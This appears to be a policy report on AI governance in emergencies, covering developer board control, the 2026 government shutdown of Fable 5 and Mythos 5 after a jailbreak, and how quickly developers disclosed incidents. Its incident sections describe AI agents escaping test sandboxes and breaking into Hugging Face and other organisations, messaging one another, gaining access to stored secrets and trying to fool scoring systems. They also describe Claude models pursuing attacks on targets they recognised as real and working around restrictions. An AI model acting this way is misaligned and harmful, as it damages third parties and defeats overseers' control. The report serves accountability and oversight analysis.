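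This oversight has two weaknesses in an emergency. When the restructuring took effect, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the people supervising the company were mostly supervising themselves. The committee's clearest power is also limited to releases, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in one of OpenAI's own tests. An assessor should ask whether the committee can order the company to stop an internal test or a training run, and how quickly its members can meet. It would also help to know whether the committee or the executives decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because a decision by the committee would show that it has used its power at least once.

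Anthropic divides control differently. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who may not directly hold shares in the company, elects a majority of the board. Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, became a trustee in 2025, so at least one of them has known national security officials for years. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in its filing to go public that its seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, would also hold one share through a company of their own. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's choice of directors.

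In an emergency, this arrangement would give Anthropic's leaders less reason to hesitate before withdrawing a profitable model, because public shareholders could not remove them for it. It does less to protect the public from the founders' own mistakes. The trust can act only through the directors it elects. Those directors could dismiss Amodei, but they would then face the problem that OpenAI's board faced. The other founders would still have 50.1% of most votes, and the staff might well side with them.

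The arrangement could also change. The founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the rules behind it can be amended. An official relying on the trust should find out whose consent an amendment requires and whether the government would learn of it beforehand.

Anthropic's safety policy gives its founders more power. Under the version in force in 2025, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model was safe enough to release. Jared Kaplan, who held that post, co-founded the company with the chief executive. Two people who have worked together for years can decide fast, which is useful in an emergency, but they may overlook the same problems.

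Neither company's structure has yet been publicly tested by a disagreement between its safety body and its chief executive. On paper, OpenAI's structure looks stronger for stopping a release, and Anthropic's looks stronger for resisting investors.

### Nvidia's eleven days

Nvidia mostly sells chips, so its chief executive would matter less than OpenAI's in most AI emergencies. But Jensen Huang represented the company at the White House when it signed the Joint Commitment on 29 September 2026, and he was out of office 44 days later. According to Duball, he had told reporters at the White House that developers were "moving together as one".

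Nvidia's board announced an investigation on 8 November, after reports that Huang had had extramarital affairs, one of them with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she was a Chinese asset. Two days later Nvidia named Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm to conduct the investigation. On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive and as a director. Colette Kress became interim chief executive while remaining chief financial officer, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair.

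This was a much more orderly start than OpenAI's. The company named an experienced deputy at once, outside lawyers were already at work, and no senior staff walked out that day.

Five days later Huang apologized in a post on X and offered to come back. Hanson reports in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* that within hours Jones told analysts the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". Jones refused to take questions about it, and none of the eight analysts who spoke asked about Huang by name. Nvidia had just reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, so it was in little financial danger.

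The refusal lasted six days. Nvidia's shares fell sharply that week, and technology executives including Elon Musk campaigned for Huang's return. On Sunday 22 November President Trump posted that he hoped the company would reinstate Huang. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him the next day (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). By midday the shares had risen roughly 34% (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*), and Trump had taken credit for the decision.

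The directors said they had received input from senior levels of the US government and were confident that Huang posed no national security risk. If they had accepted his resignation because of that risk, new information from the government would be a good reason to reverse that decision. But on 17 November Jones had said the reason was behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, and the government could not clear Huang of that. The board did say it was satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead", but its own investigation had not finished.

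In fairness, Nvidia's directors work for shareholders, unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, and the shareholders had made their wishes very clear. The reversal may have been good for the company. But it should worry an assessor that Nvidia gave up an explicit public position so quickly under pressure from a falling share price, a campaign by other executives and a request from the president. A company that decided to keep a popular model switched off could face the same three pressures.

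Some of what the board did during Huang's absence lasted longer. Nvidia set up a standing committee of directors to oversee national security and export controls. Orton reports that the company was also looking for a chief compliance officer, that Jones remained chair and that the investigation would continue. At OpenAI, too, Altman got his job back but the investigation went ahead. In both cases the new procedures were easier to keep than the decision about the leader. Officials therefore have reason to ask for standing rules and committees, including the board committees that the Joint Commitment calls for, and to rely less on a board's willingness to confront one person.

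### What to ask a developer

An assessor can learn a good deal from four questions, provided that the company answers with names and documents.

| Question | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a shutdown? | The names of those who may do it, and the systems each may stop without asking anyone | Only the chief executive can, or a committee has to meet first |
| Who can reverse it? | The written rule for restarting, and everyone who must agree | The executive responsible for sales can restart the system alone |
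| Who deputises? | Two deputies for each name, and the date when each last practised | The deputies are new, or have never given the order in a drill |
| Who outside the company has their numbers? | The contact list that officials hold, and the date of the last test call | Only the company's lobbyists are on it |

The company's list of people who can give an emergency order should include someone who works at night. The chief executive may be on a flight or may have just been fired, as OpenAI's was on 17 November 2023. The company should also be able to show that its engineers will obey an order from anyone on the list. Otherwise an engineer may spend half an hour looking for a manager to confirm it.

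The assessor should examine who can reverse a shutdown as closely as who can order one. Suppose the head of security cuts off a group of agents at two in the morning, and the chief executive turns them back on at six because a large customer has complained. If the rules allow this, the head of security can stop the agents only until the chief executive overrules the decision. The assessor should also ask about outsiders who could press for a reversal. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, and Trump had none at Nvidia, but both helped to reverse a board's decision. A cloud provider or a major investor might also help to reverse a shutdown.

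Deputies are harder to judge from a document. Murati was a well-qualified deputy, but within two days she was trying to bring back the person she had replaced. Kress had to run Nvidia's finances and the whole company at the same time. It is worth asking each deputy privately what they would do if the chief executive, after an argument with the board, told them to ignore the board's order. A deputy who has never thought about this is unlikely to decide well during an emergency.

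Contact lists go out of date quickly because company leaders and officials change jobs. Sutskever and Murati had both left OpenAI by the end of September 2024, less than a year after the crisis. A list that officials update every quarter could have missed Shear's entire term as chief executive, which began late on a Sunday and was over by Wednesday. Companies should have to report a change the same day, and officials should call the numbers occasionally, without warning and preferably at a weekend.

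## Judging whether governments have earned developers' trust

A developer that answers an official's call in an emergency also takes a risk, and it may have only minutes to decide whether to believe the caller.

The three parts of trustworthiness (ability, benevolence and integrity) apply to governments with some adjustment. Ability means that a government has people who understand the models and stay in their jobs long enough for companies to know them. Integrity means that it follows its announced rules and gives the real reasons for its orders. Benevolence is harder to apply, because officials owe their loyalty to the public, not companies. But a developer can reasonably expect them not to use emergency powers to punish a critic or favour a rival. In 2026 the US government's dealings with Anthropic tested all three qualities.

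### The fight over military use of Claude

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the dates of the dispute from a later court opinion.

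President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and Anthropic learned of it by email the next day. No American business had ever received this label, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The label kept Claude out of the armed forces and stopped defence contractors from using it on Pentagon work.

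Both sides had a reasonable position on the contract. A general would not want a supplier to decide which lawful missions the army may carry out, and a company may refuse to sell its product for uses it considers dangerous. If they could not agree, the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. The label went much further because it also threatened Anthropic's business with other companies.

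Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the first designation and Trump's ban, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On 27 August she blocked the designation permanently. MeriTalk reports that she found the government had retaliated unlawfully and denied Anthropic due process, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. She also found that the government had not acted as if it genuinely feared that Anthropic would sabotage its software.

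The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat Claude as a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge. CCIA, an association of technology companies, objected to the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) because it leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

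Even if the appeals court is right about the law, developers now know that a quarrel over contract terms can end in a national-security label. Lin's finding of retaliation is strong evidence against the government's benevolence, because she made it after hearing both sides. But it concerns how the Pentagon and the White House responded to one contract, and other officials tried to keep that fight out of their own dealings with the company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met Amodei on 17 April, both sides went into the meeting wanting to keep the Pentagon dispute separate.

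### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

The White House wanted to talk because Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills worried banks and security agencies. For a few weeks the two sides cooperated. Anthropic gave the model to 12 American companies, then to about 40 more in consultation with the agencies. It later sent the government a list of 111 further organizations, which officials approved.

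Then Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that this damaged trust and that the NSA was already pushing for export controls before Anthropic's next release. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

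Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and obtained information about software flaws that the model should have withheld.

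The table below reconstructs what followed, mainly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Eastern Time | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | Anthropic told the government several times about the planned release, and nobody objected | A source close to Anthropic |
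| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent about the jailbreak | Sources familiar with Amazon |
| 12 June, early | Officials spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model | An official |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models because of a "national security threat" | A source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The export-control order arrived | Anthropic |
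| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lost access | Axios |

The two sides disagree about how much notice Anthropic had. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, summarizing a Politico report, says officials tried to persuade the company for around 24 hours. According to Digital Today, they took about 75 minutes to get Amodei on the phone, and he then had three calls with about six senior officials. Bessent told him he was making the wrong decision. But Amazon called officials on Thursday night, according to Axios, and the order arrived before 6 p.m. on Friday. The 24 hours therefore probably include the time officials spent talking among themselves and having the NSA review Amazon's findings.

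The accounts mostly fit together if officials spent Friday morning asking Anthropic to withdraw the model and began to threaten only at 1 pm. Anthropic would then have had several hours' notice of the request and 90 minutes' notice of a deadline. Officials also told Anthropic that an order was coming, but the order took effect as soon as it arrived. Whether anybody explained the threat remains in dispute. Anthropic says the officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

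The order barred any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without a government licence. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, once he realized this would happen. Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal.

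Anthropic received an order that it thought was wrong and obeyed it within five hours. This is encouraging evidence about the developer, although disobeying carried criminal penalties.

### The settlement

By that Sunday, Anthropic's engineers were in Washington to show that the company had already dealt with the problem. The NSA and CAISI told Anthropic that its changes weren't good enough, and it made more changes. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

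Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists three commitments in Lutnick's final letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or "should circumstances change". He set no criteria for this and offered no hearing or appeal. A promise to address security risks is too vague for an outsider to judge whether Anthropic has kept it, so Anthropic depends on Lutnick's opinion.

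Anthropic gave more detail in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests. It also promised to:

- give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own staff to help them
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
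- provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research
- monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find the technique. If the two sides had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about what score to give.

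By September, Lutnick was satisfied. "We trust Anthropic," he said in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), because "they've done what we asked." This describes obedience, which is a poor basis for delegating authority. In an emergency, the company might have to act before anyone tells it what to do, or tell officials that their order would make things worse.

### Whether the order was justified

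The officials argue that they acted fast on a serious warning after persuasion had failed. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said they asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon*, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had insisted "this is not a real issue", while a source close to the company denied that it refused to fix the problem (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

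Several facts support the officials. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from exaggerating. At least five other companies also called officials, and the administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings before deciding that the evidence was sufficient. Anthropic had repeatedly described models of this class as too dangerous for the public to use without strong safeguards.

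Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. It tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's tests suggest that what Amazon got out of Fable 5 was already available elsewhere. But officials could worry more about the next jailbreak, since only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking skills. Anthropic's answer was that it had set the safeguards to block many harmless requests, so that a small gap would let through only harmless ones, and that nobody had found a technique that unlocked the rest.

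A short pause seems defensible given what officials knew that Friday. Their use of export controls is harder to defend. These controls require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad, and giving it to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that people who use a model online receive only its answers, never its weights or code. The Commerce Department itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on large numbers of its answers.

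Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and told Anthropic that officials feared such users might get the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). But the order covered every foreigner, including the British. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but criticizes the lack of standards. He notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because existing law had not traditionally covered it.

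The poor legal fit is also a problem for the government's integrity, because officials wanted the models offline for everyone, including Americans, but wrote an order that restricted only foreigners. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. A developer that receives an emergency order needs to know what officials actually want, especially if its engineers have to improvise.

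The case for a vindictive motive is mostly circumstantial. Hegseth celebrated the export controls and said they proved the Pentagon was right to throw Anthropic out. Adam Thierer, of the libertarian R Street Institute, said the administration's first priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. The settlement gives his denial some support, because none of the commitments either side made public concerned military use. If officials had imposed the controls to win the dispute, they would probably have asked for a commitment on military use.

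On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick when officials first told the developer of their concern, whether the developer had a chance to fix the problem, and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard (Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). An assessor could ask the same questions about any emergency order.

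### GPT-5.6 and the licensing argument

How officials treated OpenAI's next model is a partial test of whether they singled out Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning to open the model to everyone. Officials approved a broad release on 8 July.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
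|---|---|---|
| When officials intervened | Three days after public release | Before release |
| How they intervened | An order backed by criminal and civil penalties | A request |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | No customers | Partners whose names OpenAI had shared with the government |
| Time until officials allowed a broad release | 18 days | 12 days |

The comparison with OpenAI makes it less likely that officials were simply pursuing a grudge. On the weekend of the shutdown, an official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, and officials then intervened with OpenAI's newest model. But they treated OpenAI more gently, perhaps because it had not yet released its model or because it agreed when they asked. Officials have not published a test that would let anyone rule out favouritism.

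In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner makes the broader argument that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public. He argues that companies cooperate because they have seen what happened to Anthropic, so the system is voluntary in name only. Conner made the same case in Lawfare in October, so the two articles are not independent support for it. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

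"Licensing" seems a fair description of the pressure on a company with a model at Mythos's level, though the administration could object that OpenAI agreed to a request and that two interventions in one month are not a system. A normal licensing system, however, would tell applicants what they had to do. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, argues in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but calls the current approach the worst version of licensing.

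The James Madison Institute opposes any such power because it believes a later administration would inherit it and use it politically. It prefers voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before release. Such testing might have caught Amazon's jailbreak in time, but it would not have settled what to do if Anthropic and the testers disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was.

These arguments matter for emergencies because companies learn from how officials react to bad news. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. A developer that finds a flaw in its model now has a reason not to report it until it has a fix, particularly since states can act too, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November.

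### Officials' capacity and turnover

The government showed some ability in the June talks. Within days it had specialists who could meet with Anthropic's engineers and find problems with their repairs. Anthropic later reported that CAISI's researchers considered both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, their view of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with an order to shut the model down, and it would be useful to know whether anyone consulted them before the government issued it.

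However, it was hard to tell who was in charge. Jassy took his warning to Bessent, whose department does not oversee AI testing. The talks that followed involved the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports that the cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. The White House said they were working closely together.

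Officials also kept leaving. Sacks had already stepped down as the White House's AI czar, and Sriram Krishnan, the other main architect of its AI policy, was due to leave by the end of June. Cairncross's head of policy was planning to leave as well. By October, Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force was also dealing with the companies. A developer might have called Bessent in April, Lutnick in June and Clayton in October about the same kind of problem.

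CAISI ought to provide continuity, but its budget was small, and by November it had no permanent leader and its third name since early 2025. The first name emphasized safety, the second standards and innovation, and the third superintelligence, so a company could reasonably wonder what the center's job was. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said officials' dismissive attitude to the risks had led to "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", according to PYMNTS, citing Politico. Khan worked for the other party, but CAISI's small budget partly supports his complaint.

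Britain has the opposite problem. The UK AI Security Institute has far more money than CAISI and has kept the same core task, testing models, since 2023, but the law behind it has hardly changed. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but ministers repeatedly put off the bill. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee still listed the lack of a power to stop a model among the gaps in British law. Waiting has some advantages, since a bill written in 2024 would have missed the problems that AI agents caused in 2026. But developers can't prepare to obey a law that doesn't exist, and Britain has changed prime minister at least twice since the Bletchley summit.

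The June order also showed how little control Britain has over its access to American models. Its institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet British users lost the model that Friday because of a decision in Washington. Al Carns, a member of parliament, said those users included hospitals. A British emergency plan that relies on an American model, for example to find and repair weak points during a cyberattack, needs a substitute in case the US government cuts off access.

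### The disagreement over slowing development

On 12 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that the industry needed to slow, or "pace", AI development so that oversight and security could keep up. The White House played down the risk and argued that slowing down would help China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, by Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, describes this split.

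In June the administration accused Anthropic of not taking a danger seriously enough, but three months later the companies were more alarmed than the White House. One explanation is that they had different dangers in mind. The June dispute was about criminals and foreign spies misusing a model. Over the summer, AI agents broke out of tests and into other companies' systems, and by September developers were also worried about what the models might do by themselves.

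The White House's position is defensible. Nguyen himself warns that even if American developers slow down, businesses will keep adopting Chinese models that anyone can download. The companies calling for restraint also led the market, and a general slowdown might protect that lead. But Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and to let them publish their findings without the companies' editorial control, which could embarrass the companies.

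Later that month the White House and six companies signed the Joint Commitment, so they could evidently agree on internal controls and audits. None of its four main points concerns the speed of development, which leaves a gap in the shared understanding that mission command requires. Suppose a developer discovers that agents in a training run have been copying themselves to machines they should not be able to reach. Its engineers might want to stop all training for a month while they find out why. An official who is mainly worried about China might accept a pause of a few hours and then press the company to resume. Both could be acting in good faith, and the Joint Commitment doesn't settle whose judgement should prevail.

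## Measuring how quickly and fully developers reported the incidents of 2026

When AI agents got into other people's systems during tests in 2026, the organizations running them had to decide whom to tell while still working out what had happened.

Real incidents are the best evidence available because they show how companies act under pressure. A company whose AI agents have just attacked a third party has to act on incomplete facts while the victim waits, its lawyers worry and its competitors watch, much as it would in an emergency. Promises and lobbying letters are weaker evidence because companies can prepare them at leisure.

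This evidence has limits, though. The incidents of 2026 caused no known injuries, and the companies had days rather than minutes to respond. We also know only about incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so a company that searches its records thoroughly will look worse, at least for a while, than one that never searches.

### Four measures

- **Time to detect** runs from the first harmful act against an outsider until staff realize that their own system did it. An alert that staff misread does not stop the clock.
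- **Time to tell those harmed** runs from that realization until the company contacts the victims.
- **Time to tell the government** runs from the same moment until the company notifies a public body that could act.
- **Completeness of the first account** compares the company's first public statement with what later came out about the victims, the systems involved and any earlier warnings. Leaving out something the company already knew is worse than leaving out something it had yet to discover.

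The first two measures should be kept separate, because a company that takes nine days to notice an attack and then calls the victim within an hour has been honest, but the victim has still gone nine days without help.

### When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

Published accounts disagree about when the attack began. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates it from 9 to 13 July. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Reuters that it ran from 11 to 13 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were already misusing other outside services on 9 July but did not compromise Hugging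 Face's systems until 11 July, which explains the difference.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had also told the FBI by the time OpenAI contacted it about the attack, but neither company has published the date of that contact.

The date of first contact is also disputed. Wolf and three other people told Reuters that the two companies first communicated on 20 July. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible for the attack. Both accounts could be true if Wolf meant the first contact about who was responsible.

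An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July it linked them to the Hugging Face incident and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. Forlini takes a Reuters story to mean only that OpenAI found out some time after Hugging Face's disclosure, which is consistent with 20 July. Fox Business' summary of the same story could be read as saying that OpenAI knew as early as 16 July, which would make the customer inquiry look evasive. OpenAI said the Reuters story contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

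On these dates, OpenAI took nine days to detect the break-in at Hugging Face, or 11 days counting from the first misuse of another service. It told Hugging Face the same day it detected the break-in. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, based on a Wall Street Journal report, counts roughly from the attack. Nearly all of that delay came before OpenAI knew about the break-in, though the headline could suggest that the company withheld the news.

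OpenAI has not said publicly when it first told a government about the incident. Its announcement of 21 July and the updates it added a week later do not mention notifying one. The FBI may therefore have spent days looking for an attacker without help from the company running the agents.

### What the first account left out

When OpenAI (2026) announced the incident, it accepted that its models were responsible, called the event unprecedented and said its findings were preliminary. Outsiders still had many questions. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had posted a list of 13 things to investigate, including whether the models had colluded.

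A week later OpenAI added that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services. It did not disclose the warnings from before the attack until August. Some of these gaps are excusable because investigators were still going through a huge volume of records. On 5 July, however, OpenAI's security staff had dealt with a serious intrusion by agents into the company's own research systems, and the announcement 16 days later did not mention it.

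In its 28 July update, OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe as the compromise of Hugging Face. That claim is hard to defend because on 19 July agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's responders were already repairing the damage on 20 July. The company may have meant only attacks on outsiders, but it did not say so.

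The August report was much fuller. It ran to 37 pages but still left out the instructions that OpenAI had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had at least three chances to notice the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after another alert, responders took the affected software offline and made repairs. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

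*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that what the company's team saw in May was not apparent to the leaders handling the 5 July incident. This should worry anyone planning for an emergency, because an official who had called those leaders on 5 July might have received an honest answer that was reassuring but wrong. The company would have acted with integrity but lacked the ability to give an accurate report.

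Other reports describe more general warnings. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*, more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter described staff as unsurprised by the hack but "freaked out". Some of them said OpenAI had been warned that its approach to training could lead to such an incident. The Stack quotes the Financial Times as reporting that earlier tests had shown models could escape and attempt real damage. The sources are anonymous, and people tend to remember their warnings as clearer than they were. But their account fits the events of May and June, and the later New York Times report about ignored staff concerns.

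OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. That excuse is fair for the messages in May, which must have looked like a curiosity, but weaker for the decision on 27 June, when staff already knew that agents were moving through the network.

Shutting the models down also took time. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving that family of models, but they later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. A company can therefore give officials a sincere but mistaken report that it has switched a model off.

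### The terms for outside investigators

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research work at its offices for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' work and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the engagement. METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

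OpenAI also chose the period the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were out of scope.

These terms were arguably too narrow. METR had recently said that a proper investigation needs access to the models involved and their training data, as well as records and interviews, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI it got records and interviews but could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had made inaccessible to its own researchers too. That precaution was sensible, but it limited what METR could investigate. Most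 importantly, none of the seven questions covered how quickly OpenAI noticed the attack or whom it told. For three of the four measures, the public still depends mainly on OpenAI's account and on reporters' sources.

METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and they say this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting and editing. UK AISI faces the same pressure to be tactful.

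The investigation was still useful. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and their findings corrected its first account. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were looking for the test's answers. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the scoring system.

### Anthropic's disclosures from July to October

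OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

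Anthropic reported the incidents quickly once it had found them. It found them on a Friday, contacted the three organizations the following Monday and told the public that Thursday. By then it had reached only two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. But the earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months or more to detect them. Waiting over a weekend to tell victims would also be too slow in an emergency. In the most serious case, Claude had taken credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.

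The first account was detailed but incomplete. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found runs that its search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. Preparing for an outside review had improved the record before the reviewers finished, and perhaps before they began.

Anthropic also came to judge the incidents more harshly. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. To Anthropic's credit, its July post had already included facts that supported this conclusion, such as one model continuing its attack after recognizing that the target was real.

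On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another group of cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including some sites run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

One of these cases damaged Anthropic more than its size would suggest. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, so it probably wasted little of their time, but they reasonably called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Because the victim was a public authority, Anthropic could have informed both the party harmed and a government with one call. It is unclear how much of the delay came before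 Anthropic noticed the tip. An assessor should ask, because slow detection calls for better monitoring, whereas a company that knows about a problem and waits can't be relied on to report one.

Other developers had similar problems. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

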